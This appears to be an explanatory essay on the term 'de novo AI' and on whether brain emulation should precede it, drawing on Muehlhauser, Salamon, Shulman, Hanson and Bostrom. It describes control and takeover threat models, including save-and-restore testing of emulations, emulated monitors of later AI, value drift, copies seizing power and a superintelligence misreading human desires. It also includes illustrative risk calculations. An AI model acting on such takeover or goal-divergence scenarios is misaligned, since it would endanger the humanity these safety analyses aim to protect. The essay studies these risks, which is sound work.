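# "De novo AI" and the debate over whether to emulate brains first

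## What "de novo AI" means and where the term came from

De novo AI is machine intelligence, at human level or above, whose software people invent from scratch. "De novo" is Latin for "anew", and the term makes sense mainly in contrast to whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer model of a scanned brain that is accurate enough to reproduce that person's thinking and behaviour. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon drew this contrast in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They wrote that emulation reuses the software for intelligence that evolution has already produced, while de novo AI "requires inventing intelligence software anew".

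Both authors worked at the Singularity Institute, a Californian research charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. They and their colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, thought it quite likely that machines would match human intelligence within the century, and that how machines got there might greatly affect whether humanity survived. Many of them leaned towards emulation as the safer technology to develop first. The economist Robin Hanson studied a related question, what it would be like to live in a society full of emulations.

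### Copying a brain, and borrowing from one

The study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) describes three steps for making an emulation: scanning, translation and simulation. First, a microscope images a brain, probably a preserved one that the process destroys, in enough detail to show the neurons and their connections. Software then turns the images into a model of which cells send signals to which and how each cell responds to the signals it receives. Finally, a computer runs the model. Chace (2015), in *Surviving AI*, puts the human brain at about 85 billion neurons with perhaps a thousand connections each, so the translation step would have to model something like 85 trillion connections correctly.

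In principle, emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of thought. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, compares it to porting software. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can write an emulator for the old machine's language and leave the program alone. Miller (2012), in *Singularity Rising*, similarly says that someone can write an emulator for Atari games without knowing why a particular game has blue dots in it.

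The modeller does need to know how much detail matters, and opinions on this differ widely. The connections plus a simple model of each neuron might be enough, or the model may have to track the states of cell membranes and the concentrations of neurotransmitters. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of a workshop, sets out a scale of possible levels of detail, and the workshop's participants expected the necessary level to be one of three adjacent ones. On the report's hardware projections, a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the coarsest of the three by 2019, the middle one by 2033 and the finest by 2044. The physicist Richard Jones holds that only a simulation at the level of molecules would do, and that the project is therefore infeasible.

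Scanning may also have to capture more than anatomy. Sandberg and Bostrom saw a need for a research push on inferring what neurons and synapses do from what they look like. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a more recent essay from Asimov Press, treats recording brain activity as a separate requirement, alongside reconstructing the wiring and building the digital model.

The term "whole brain emulation" is older than "de novo AI", and its origin is clearer. In *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), Koene recalls coining it in February or March 2000 on a mailing list about mind uploading. He thought "uploading" suited the transfer of a mind out of its biological brain, and he wanted a separate term for running an exact copy of the mind's functions on other hardware. Few writers have kept to this distinction, and "emulation", "upload" and Hanson's "em" are all used for the resulting mind.

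An engineer can also take ideas from the brain without copying one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, calls the result neuromorphic AI. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) uses the term for AI that mimics some of the organisation of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but lacks the fidelity of a proper emulation. A designer might, for example, borrow the way cortical layers pass signals to one another, or a rule by which connections strengthen with use, and then train the machine on any data. Such a machine would not have any person's memories, and if its makers took only a few insights from the brain, it might differ greatly from a human in other ways too.

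Arguments about which kind of machine to build first also refer to the control problem, which is the problem of ensuring that a machine smarter than its makers does what they intend. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) illustrate why this is hard. If programmers told a very powerful machine to satisfy human desires, it might do best by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground, because people's existing desires are incoherent and conflict with one another.

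Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence rises from human level to far above it. These writers use "intelligence explosion" for a very fast takeoff driven by machines that improve their own design. Hardware overhang is existing computing power beyond what the first human-level machine needs, which that machine could use at once. If the first such program needed only a thousandth of its owner's computers, the owner could have a thousand copies running the same day. A larger overhang therefore tends to mean a faster takeoff. *Superintelligence 27* (2015) points out that this also leaves less time for anyone to respond.

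### The history of the name

No one seems to have formally introduced the term "de novo AI". The 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference in New York, already covered both routes to machine intelligence. *Singularity Summit 2009* lists Anders Sandberg speaking on a technical roadmap for emulation, and Itamar Arel and Ben Goertzel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of tasks humans can. A write-up of the talks, Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, contrasts brain emulation with "the synthetic approach" of Arel, Goertzel and Jürgen Schmidhuber. So "synthetic" was in some use about five years before Bostrom's book made it a technical term.

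The philosopher David Chalmers also spoke at that summit. In his 2010 essay on the singularity, the corresponding phrase is "non-human-based AI".

The term "de novo AI" was in use by the beginning of March 2010, when Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, used it in a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place. Shulman reported that people at the two institutes agreed it would probably be better to have brain emulations before de novo AI, though he warned that further analysis could overturn that judgement. He did not define the phrase, which suggests that he expected readers to know it or guess it easily, and someone may well have used it earlier. Even Shulman did not yet use it consistently. A few weeks before, in the Oxford lecture *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman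 (2010) had discussed emulations alongside plain "artificial intelligence". Salamon's 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, referred to "less humanlike" systems rather than "de novo AI".

The chapter that gave the term its definition went through several public drafts, and the drafts show why its authors came to need it. In November 2011, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2011), in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, sorted machine minds into four types:

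- transparent AI, whose programmers write its code explicitly and largely understand it;
- opaque AI, which its creators do not understand in this way, perhaps because it is a messy collection of modules by different teams;
- whole brain emulation;
- hybrids of these.

They proposed the name "digital intelligence" for the whole group. They explained in a footnote that they wanted one term for human-level AI and emulations, and did not want to stretch "AI" to cover both.

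Readers on LessWrong disliked the scheme. One objected that transparency is a matter of degree, and that an emulation would be very opaque. Another compared the list to a classification of higher animals into mammals, birds with light feathers and birds with dark feathers.

In the next draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon let "AI" include emulations, which the footnote had excluded. They then needed a term for all other AI, and used "de novo AI" in both the draft and the published chapter. They knew that naming a group by what it excludes gives little information about its members. In the draft, they compared speaking of "non-human intelligence" to speaking of "non-platypus animals".

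They still found it useful for forecasting. They saw emulation as an engineering problem, mostly a matter of scaling up microscopy and brain simulation, and so fairly predictable. De novo AI, in contrast, depended on discoveries that nobody could list in advance. One reader of the draft answered that this was only half right. A forecaster might be able to use existing technology to work out the date by which emulation should have arrived, but could say much less about how early it could come. The objection seems sound, and it weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it.

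When the chapter appeared, a companion chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm in the same volume already used the term. They discuss the difficulty of writing human values into a machine, and in a note they restrict their discussion to what Chalmers calls "non-human-based AI" and Muehlhauser and Salamon call "de novo AI".

### Where the labels part company

The equivalence in that note is only approximate. Muehlhauser and Helm exclude AI "based on the human mind", giving emulation as an example. A network modeled on the human cortex is arguably also based on the human mind, at least in part. Yet Muehlhauser and Salamon count connectionist research, the study of artificial neural networks, among the approaches to de novo AI, because people still have to work out the software themselves.

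In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead divides machine intelligence into emulations, neuromorphic AI, and "synthetic AI", which is everything else. A brain-inspired design can therefore be de novo by Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 definition without being synthetic. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom also writes of "de novo artificial intelligence" but does not say how the two terms relate. A set of diagrams of the book posted on LessWrong in 2014 gives "algorithmic" and "de novo" AI as other names for synthetic AI, which is an understandable mistake by the 2012 definition.

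The difference in terms affects the debate. Someone who recognises only emulation and de novo AI will ask which should come first. Bostrom wanted a separate class for neuromorphic AI because he thought that work on emulation might produce it by accident, and that it might be more dangerous because it would be a half-understood copy of the brain.

With three classes, Bostrom also had to distinguish neuromorphic machines from emulations, since copies can be poor. A low-fidelity emulation might be recognisably human without matching any particular person. A worse one might do some human jobs but be otherwise alien. In a note to chapter 14, he counts a system as an emulation if it reproduces the values, or the full range of cognitive and evaluative tendencies, of a particular individual or a generic human being. (Evaluative tendencies are, roughly, dispositions to want, prefer and approve of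 things.) A brain-derived machine that fails this test is neuromorphic, however much of the brain its makers scanned.

This is a test of results, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition concerns where the software came from. The two give compatible answers for most imaginable machines but conflict over software made from a botched brain scan.

| Machine | De novo AI or emulation? | Synthetic, neuromorphic or emulation? |
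|---|---|---|
| A reasoning program that people write by hand | De novo | Synthetic |
| A network modelled on the cortex | De novo | Neuromorphic |
| An accurate scan of one individual | Emulation | Emulation |
| A scan that can work but has lost the person's values | Closer to emulation, since evolution wrote most of the software | Neuromorphic |

Bostrom's test has the advantage of identifying what people hoped to get from emulation, a machine with human motives. But it would be hard to apply, because nobody has a list of the full range of human tendencies, and a machine could pass for a normal person in an office for years while lacking some that only show under unusual conditions. The definition by origin is easier to check, because a laboratory knows whether it started from a scan, but a machine's origin doesn't establish whether the human motives survived.

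Cortex-like networks are hard to classify under either scheme. In the draft of their chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that other forms of AI require inventing intelligence anew "to varying degrees", which is surely more accurate than the yes-or-no distinction that "anew" suggests by itself. A team that copies the brain's learning rules has less left to invent than a team that starts from logic. Bostrom's scheme leaves unclear how much a design must resemble the brain to count as neuromorphic. His definition refers to mimicking "some aspects of cortical organization", which could include or exclude the many artificial neural networks that share little with the cortex beyond the general idea of simple units with adjustable connections. That choice mattered little in 2014 but became harder to avoid with large language models.

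## The case for reaching brain emulation first

Salamon and Shulman expected emulations to go on to build de novo AI themselves, and thought that they might be better placed than biological humans to do it safely. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state". If human researchers can design a machine with abilities like their own, emulations of those researchers can too, and sooner, because they can run faster and in as many copies as the hardware allows. Even without de novo AI, emulations could try out variations on their own brains, a clan of copies of one person could seize power, and long competition could wear away any human trait that doesn't help with work.

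Salamon thinks business as usual isn't stable either, and could end in human extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion, whether controlled or uncontrolled. She therefore asks whether a period with emulations would improve the odds of a good outcome, and thinks it probably would.

In her 2011 abstract, Salamon cites an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of whom agreed with her that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. She gives neither the number of participants nor the wording of the question, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample, so the poll is evidence mainly of what this group believed in 2009.

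### Human motives and a known psychology

An emulation of a particular person starts with that person's goals, habits and scruples. The makers of a de novo AI have to supply its goals themselves, and Salamon thinks machines could have a far wider range of goals than animals, whose goals already vary widely. Emulation therefore seems to avoid much of the control problem.

Emulating brains first would also let people prepare, because they could start now on rules for emulated humans, while nobody can write detailed rules for a machine whose design is unknown. Salamon's abstract suggests using existing psychology to help choose whom to scan, and using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do what the rule-maker wants. For example, a project might require emulations of two different people to approve every change to an AI's code, and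 could test this rule on its ordinary staff years in advance.

However, psychologists know only how humans behave in human circumstances, and nobody has yet had ten thousand copies or lived at a thousand times the normal speed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange of blog posts in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, expected emulations to resent exploitation as humans do. He also expected clever people who had seemed nice at first to go slowly insane, all in the same way. Because copies share their weaknesses, a thousand copies of a sound person are not a thousand independent safeguards. Salamon herself said only that emulations would "maybe" care about our survival, and Bostrom also had doubts about their motives.

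Much would depend on whom the project scans. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain and might well fail, so living volunteers would tend to be unusually willing to take risks, which is a bad trait in someone about to design a superhuman machine. Scanning the dead would partly avoid this problem. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggests that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies are frozen in the hope of revival. In the 2008 exchange, Hanson expected commercial projects to choose people for their sanity as emulations and their earning power, while Shulman expected a government to look for loyalty.

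### Testing one mind many times

A project can save an emulation's state, watch how the emulation behaves in one situation, then restore the saved state and try a different situation. The restored emulation remembers nothing of the earlier trial, so it can't learn what the examiners are looking for. Salamon imagined using such tests to learn how a given mind behaves in a given job, then building an organisation out of copies in narrow, well-tested roles. She illustrated the idea with the Panopticon, a prison design in which a single guard can see every cell, and acknowledged that the picture was somewhat dystopian.

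Shulman had described a harsher version in 2008 that a government might use. The government would test copies exhaustively, some of them to destruction, and periodically restore its working emulations from old data. Earlier versions of the same minds would check whether learning had altered their values. These measures should limit value drift, which is unintended change in a mind's goals as it learns or is modified.

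An emulation restored to an earlier state forgets everything it has learned since, so a project that resets its researchers every month limits how far their values drift but has to pass on their discoveries in notes. Testing for long-term stability is also slow. To learn whether a person stays sane through a thousand subjective years, examiners have to run a copy through all of them, which takes as long as the job itself unless the test runs on faster hardware.

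Testing also raises the question of how the emulations are treated. In 2008, Hanson described how companies would try many shortcuts in the emulation software and check each time that the result was still sane. Yudkowsky answered that an economist should at least mention when a company's plan involves torture and murder. Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical in such experiments on a willing emulation. Salamon granted that moral objections might prevent intensive testing, and that a totalitarian government could use the same technique to keep people's goals fixed. She thought emulations would have some advantages even without such testing. For instance, they might never die of old age, so they might take a longer view and fewer risks.

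### Faster thought and the value of a lead

Computers get faster while human brains do not, so each year a researcher can do more by brute force without understanding the result. Salamon quoted Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The trend would stop for emulated researchers, because they would speed up along with the computers. If an experimental AI takes 30 days to train, a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as about 82 years, which leaves plenty of time to think about what the program is doing. Salamon added in the abstract that emulations would have more thinking time per unit of computing power, which should favour theory over brute force. Many copies of fast emulations could also monitor later, less humanlike machines.

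Hanson had noticed the same effect in 1994, as a point about economics. Computers would seem slow to a fast upload, so it would find them less useful and use them less.

All this slows the AI only from the emulations' point of view. A rival laboratory with ordinary staff and a large computer still finishes its training run in 30 days. The benefit therefore depends on the people with emulations being ahead. Salamon's best-known calculation concerns how much a lead would be worth.

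The subjective lead is the calendar lead multiplied by the emulations' speedup. Salamon takes her calendar lead from the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If the leading project's emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead gives them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* has a six-month lead and a speedup of 100,000, which gives 50,000 subjective years. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

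The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the leader keeps the lead and has fast emulations from the beginning. In his debate book with Yudkowsky, Hanson estimated that the first project to succeed could hardly be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways of making an emulation and expected news of a success to attract enormous investment. A one-year lead at a 1,000-fold speedup would still be 1,000 subjective years. But the economist James Miller, who also took part, thought that the first emulation might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. At that speed, even a four-year lead yields less than five months of thought. Shulman pointed out in the same exchange that the Manhattan Project had trouble keeping its secrets from the Soviet Union, so Salamon's historical example is not entirely reassuring either.

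Both sums also require a great deal of hardware. Running emulations faster leaves less hardware for running more of them, so a computer that could run a million emulations at human speed could run roughly a thousand at 1,000 times that speed. In four years, each of those thousand people would have 4,000 years to think, but only four years of events outside their computers, including physical experiments. That may be enough if the control problem is mainly a matter of theory, but if the only way to solve it is to build large systems and see what goes wrong, the emulations would spend much of their time waiting for results.

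They would also have to stay cooperative and patient throughout, and no institution has kept to one purpose for anything close to four thousand years. Hanson thought in 1994 that uploads might go crazy or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. A project could replace tired minds with fresh copies, though it would lose memories as described above. Every group of copies would still need to resist the temptation to finish the AI early. I think a lead would be worth much less in practice than its length in subjective years suggests, but even fifty good years would be an important gain.

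### How emulations could cause a takeoff

Emulations might also start an intelligence explosion before they had finished any safety research. For example, a project could evolve them by making many copies, altering each slightly at random, keeping those that do best on difficult tasks, and repeating the process. This requires no theory of intelligence, but without one the project can't control what else changes. Selection for intelligence could erode kindness without anyone noticing. The altered minds might eventually become intelligent enough to improve themselves without further value drift, and the outcome would then depend on how much of their original values remained. A mind that kept a human desire for power but lost its compassion could be worse than one with no human values.

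Most random changes to a brain would do harm, so the method would also produce many damaged people. Those willing to do this to copies of themselves are unlikely to be the most cautious. Long gaps between generations would help, since each improved generation could work on preventing drift. But this would work only if everyone with the technology agreed to wait, which would probably require a monopoly or strict regulation.

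It isn't clear that evolution of this kind would work. *The Age of Em* assumes that brains remain poorly understood and that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a company that could make emulation software a thousand times more efficient without driving the emulations insane could also upgrade them. If evolution does work, it may be slow by the emulations' own clock, because each altered mind needs time to show what it can do, and fast unaltered emulations could monitor the process. I still think reaching emulation first is probably safer than building a de novo AI whose goals someone has to get right from scratch, but by a much smaller margin than the phrase "human values" suggests.

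Shulman described a different route, in which emulations don't need to become any cleverer. His post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky uses three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people have put into emulation design. The hardware available to the project is *h*, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

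d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

The efficiency *e* depends on *s* because research lets the same hardware run more emulations, which adds researchers. Shulman leaves the form of *e* open. If *e* is proportional to *s*, so that *e* = *ks*, knowledge doubles every 0.69/(*hk*) years, and a government that gives the project ten times the hardware makes knowledge double ten times as fast. If the easy improvements run out and *e* grows more slowly than *s*, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *e* grows faster than *s*, the doublings get shorter, and the result is an explosion.

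Shulman thought the explosion was a real possibility because the amount of hardware available to a project could increase suddenly. A project of a few thousand human engineers would still be making good progress when its emulations became cheaper than its staff. If a government then gave it a large share of the country's server farms, it could run millions of copies of its best engineers.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Making a profit on emulations doesn't make a company better at inventing cheaper ones, he said, and anyone with money can pay for research. He argued that the company also gets no discount on its own emulations, because it could have sold the hours they spend on research at the market price. Shulman replied that the project would be the only one with cost-effective emulations, so a dollar spent on research would go much further there than anywhere else.

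I think Hanson is right about a world with a market in emulations, and Shulman is right about the time before one exists. Their disagreement is then mainly about how long that period would last. Hanson thought a company with emulations would find the revenue from selling them irresistible, and that there would be many leaks. Shulman thought no American or Chinese president who understood the matter would leave the company in private hands. They also disagreed about what the winner would do. Hanson expected self-interest to restrain the powerful, as it usually has. Shulman answered that self-interest restrains them because they can trade with other people or tax them, and that this stops being true once human labour is worth less than it costs to keep a human alive.

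### Timing and computer security

The danger of brain emulation may depend more on the order in which computing power, scanning and neuroscience advance than on emulation itself. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start. Laboratories would presumably have stored scans of many people by the time someone worked out how to run them, so the first emulations would not all have to be copies of one person.

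Advocates of emulation can't claim in full both the benefit of slow computers and the lead time calculated from a 1,000-fold speedup. That speedup requires far more computing power than a first emulation needs at human speed, and such a hardware overhang would also make the change sudden. If emulation came early, on machines that could barely run it, everyone would have time to adjust, but the leading project wouldn't gain millennia of thinking time.

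Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that the safety of emulation depends heavily on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily take it. Poor security could also harm the emulations themselves. Hanson wrote in 1994 that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves under torture. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and free software, provided that computers can be made secure. But openness would give away the lead on which Salamon's 4,000 years depend.

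Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. More funding might ease it, but the same research would speed up brain-like AI.

### What Hanson predicted

Hanson has written more than anyone about a world in which emulations come first, but his reasons differ from Salamon's. In 1994, after nine years of AI research, it seemed to him that writing intelligent software might be one of the hardest design tasks. If so, computers would match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, people might learn to model cells and synapses well enough to make an upload.

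He then argues that wages would fall if such minds could copy themselves. A contract lawyer who is an upload, for example, could make a copy that borrows the price of its own hardware and repays the loan out of its wages. If she thinks a life on those terms is worth living, she keeps making copies until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept. A few lawyers like this are enough to bring down pay throughout the profession, and copies of the one who will work for least may end up doing a large share of the work. Total wealth rises, so people who own shares or other capital could still gain, but most people who live by their wages lose.

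The same process changes what uploads value. Lenders look for capable people who will work hard for little pay, so copies of those people multiply. People who regard the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party also multiply, because they can take gambles that others refuse. The uploads are still copies of real human beings, but most come to be copies of a few unusual people, and rules that planners wrote for ordinary people may not suit them. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would also favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

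In *The Age of Em*, Hanson often infers how emulations will behave from how humans typically behave, yet he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick humble workaholics who serve without complaint, in which case most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth. The objection seems strong against those details, but it weakens the safety argument less, because docile workers are easier to govern, though they are only as safe as whoever gives them orders.

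Hanson mostly describes this future as likely, without claiming that it is safer than de novo AI. In 1994 he thought the scenario "rather likely" and urged readers to speed up uploading, because he expected a later transition to be more sudden and more unequal than an early one. He told his critics in 2008 that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, so it offers no comparison with de novo AI. When he presented *The Age of Em*, MIT IDE quoted him as calling emulations "a good guess" for the source of the next transition on the scale of farming or industry. *AGI Timelines* (2016) identifies slow progress in all other AI as one of the book's most important assumptions.

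Hanson has not dropped the idea since language models arrived. Foresight Institute's *People / Robin Hanson* lists a 2026 talk on *The Age of Em*. But he has become less definite about which technology will prevail. In a more recent post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he predicts an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms".

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, Hanson still considered emulations "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150, partly because AI's share of what the world pays for work had long been tiny and was growing very slowly. Progress since then makes that date look much too late. He came closest to stating a preference in the same piece, when he said that a world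 of emulations would be strange but would contain much more of what most people count as human value. He was judging what would be worth having in such a world, not how likely anyone is to survive the transition to it.

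## Why a second transition and brain-like by-products count against emulation

Even if a world of emulations would be worth living in, humanity would have to survive its arrival and then, later, the arrival of de novo AI. Bostrom considers both dangers in *Superintelligence* (2014, pp. 242–245). He also asks whether a project to build an emulation is likely to produce one. His answers made him much less keen on the emulation route than Salamon had been a few years earlier.

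### Three doubtful advantages

People have long experience of what human minds can and can't do, so an emulation's abilities should be easier to predict than those of a new kind of machine. Bostrom finds this plausible for an unmodified emulation. But that experience is little help in predicting how the emulation would respond to attempts to make it more intelligent. A psychologist might predict fairly well how an emulated accountant would handle a tax return, but have no idea how she would behave after someone doubled the neurons in her frontal cortex. Programmers could in principle design an AI so that they understood both its current behavior and how it would change when modified. Bostrom therefore thinks it is unclear whether an emulation or an AI would be more predictable under modification, provided that competent and safety-conscious people build the AI, which is a large assumption.

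An emulation may also lack the motives of the person it copies. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, copying human values might require a more faithful emulation than copying the ability to do a job, so a company could have a useful product before it had a safe one. Even a perfect copy might be selfish or cruel, as humans can be. Bostrom hopes that projects would choose people of exceptional virtue to emulate, but he thinks it is hard to predict how even they would act with superhuman intelligence and a chance to take over the world. Emulations would at least be more likely to have human-like motives than a machine that values only paperclips, though Bostrom leaves open how reassuring that is.

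The remaining claim is that emulation would lead to a slower takeoff. Bostrom sees two possible reasons, though he is sure of neither. Emulation uses hardware less efficiently than AI could, so there would probably be less hardware overhang when emulation arrived. An AI might also absorb all the available computers into one huge mind, while emulations would surpass humans only in speed and numbers. A slower takeoff would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several powers share the future and compete over it. Bostrom doubts that a multipolar outcome would be desirable.

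Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on Bostrom's book, thought emulation might be the more abrupt of the two routes. Most technologies improve smoothly because people design them piece by piece. In *Discontinuous paths*, she argues that emulation would be closer to stealing a finished design. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people could get better at picking locks for years without obtaining any of it, then obtain a great deal in one day. Hanson, who usually expects gradual change, agreed with part of this. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes him answering "Exactly" when Yudkowsky describes a sharp threshold in how well an emulation runs as the technology improves.

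Grace's jump is the rise to human level, while Bostrom's takeoff is the improvement after that. Emulations could arrive suddenly and then improve slowly. A sudden arrival would still take away some of the preparation time that a slow takeoff is supposed to give people.

Later writers have sometimes credited Bostrom with more enthusiasm for emulation than he showed. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) attributes to him three reasons for thinking emulation a safer path: the familiarity of human minds, their human values, and people's better ability to foresee when emulation will arrive. In the book, Bostrom calls the first two "putative" advantages and immediately doubts them. He accepts the third but gives it little weight.

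### Two transitions and their combined risk

Even if emulations arrived without disaster, de novo AI would still be possible, and Bostrom expects it to become the more powerful technology. Humans share knowledge slowly, through language, whereas copies of an AI program could transfer skills directly. Designers could also leave out the parts of the mind that evolved for problems that don't arise inside a computer. Mature AI would therefore make emulation obsolete, except as a way to preserve individual people, but emulation would not make AI obsolete. This means there would probably be two dangerous transitions if emulation came first, whereas there may be only one if AI comes first.

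Let *p*₁ be the probability that the arrival of emulation ends in an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Let *p*₂ be the probability that the second transition, to de novo AI, ends in one, given that humanity has survived the first. The second danger matters only if the first transition went well, which has probability 1 − *p*₁. The total risk is therefore

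*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂.

Bostrom gives this formula in note 24 to the chapter, on page 301. If *q* is the risk when AI comes first, then emulation first is safer only when the total is below *q*, which means that

*p*₂ < (*q* − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₁).

So emulations have to make the AI transition safer by enough to offset the risk of their own arrival. The table uses invented numbers to show how much safer that is when *q* is 0.30.

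| Risk of the emulation transition (*p*₁) | *p*₂ must be below | Total risk if *p*₂ is 0.15 | Compared with AI first (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.193 | Better |
| 0.10 | 0.222 | 0.235 | Better |
| 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.320 | Worse |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.405 | Worse |

In every row, emulations halve the risk of the AI transition, from 0.30 to 0.15. That is enough to lower the total risk when *p*₁ is 0.10, but not when it is 0.20. In the last row, emulating first would bring no benefit even if the second transition were perfectly safe.

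Bostrom does think that emulations would lower the risk of the AI transition. They would be fast and numerous, so a new AI would be less far ahead of the minds trying to control it, though he gives this little weight because the gap could still be wide. Emulations that were cleverer than most humans, or copies of the cleverest, would help more. He expects work on the control problem to depend on foresight and theory, and work on building AI to depend more on trial and error, so extra intelligence should speed up the control work more. The leading project might also turn its lead into a very long time to think, as calculated above.

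Even so, he finds it "very unclear" how the total risks of the two routes compare. He thinks people should favour emulation first only if they are quite pessimistic about how biological humans would manage the AI transition. They should also allow for the chance that civilisation will have improved by the time it has to manage that transition.

The formula leaves out anything that goes wrong between the two transitions. Earlier in the chapter, Bostrom distinguishes step risks, which come with a particular transition, from state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as a situation lasts. A world of competing emulations would presumably have state risks too. A further 8.5 per cent chance of catastrophe during that period would cancel the advantage in the second row of the table.

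### Aiming for emulation and getting something worse

All this assumes that a push for emulation would produce emulation, but it might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Bostrom discusses this kind of link between technologies on pages 236 to 238, under the term "technology coupling", which he owes to Shulman. Two technologies are coupled if developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, either as a step on the way or as an obvious next step.

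An emulation project would have to gather huge amounts of data on the brain's anatomy and build working models of pieces of cortex. AI researchers could use both long before anyone could emulate a whole brain. They have often borrowed from biology. The first artificial neurons drew on neuroanatomy, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on behaviourist psychology. The project might also discover how the brain holds a structured thought in working memory, which many AI designers would like to know.

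Bostrom calls the strength of this coupling debatable, because emulation doesn't require a theory of thought. He was firmer in an article for The Conversation, where he wrote that efforts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted, roughly human mind.

Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI is probably more dangerous than either emulation or synthetic AI, because its makers can succeed by imitation. A team that builds a synthetic mind from first principles has to understand a good deal about it. In the article, he compares this to working out the answers in an exam, which takes more understanding than copying a classmate's. An emulation team copies too, but a good enough copy has human motives as well as intelligence. A neuromorphic team may get the intelligence without the motives or the understanding. Bostrom grants that some synthetic designs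 would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones, so his claim is about what to expect on average. It also depends on the makers of synthetic AI understanding what they build, which has become harder to assume since 2014.

Someone who ranks emulation best, synthetic AI second and neuromorphic AI last could therefore get the worst result by aiming for the best. The earlier example can be extended to show how likely success would have to be. This sum is only an illustration and isn't Bostrom's. Suppose that without a push, synthetic AI comes first, at a risk of 0.30. A push yields emulation with probability *s*, at the total risk of 0.235 from the table, and otherwise yields neuromorphic AI, at a risk of 0.50. The push reduces the risk only if

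0.235*s* + 0.50(1 − *s*) < 0.30,

so *s* has to exceed about 0.75. At even odds, the push would raise the risk from 0.30 to about 0.37.

The required probability is so high because success lowers the risk by only 0.065, while failure raises it by 0.20. Emulation therefore has to be about three times as likely as neuromorphic AI, even if there is also some chance that the push changes nothing. This result is sensitive to the invented numbers. If neuromorphic AI carried a risk of 0.40, *s* would have to exceed only about 0.61. If *p*₁ were 0.20, no value of *s* would be high enough, because even successful emulation would be riskier than synthetic AI.

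Strong coupling would also weaken Grace's argument for a sudden jump. In her analogy, the technology is useless until the lock opens, but half-finished models of the brain might be very useful to AI researchers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* has recently revived this worry. If such models are useful, machine intelligence would arrive more gradually than she suggests, though much of it would be of the kind Bostrom most wanted to avoid.

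### When a push would make sense

To reduce the spillover, Bostrom suggests in note 26 that anyone who wants to promote emulation should probably support scanning technology over computer models of neurons. A good model of how neurons compute is much closer to something an AI designer can use than a scan, which mostly records how a brain is wired. Better scanning would also make computing hardware more likely to be the last obstacle, which would tend to slow the takeoff. It could also make the first emulations more varied, though Bostrom notes that this makes a multipolar outcome more likely.

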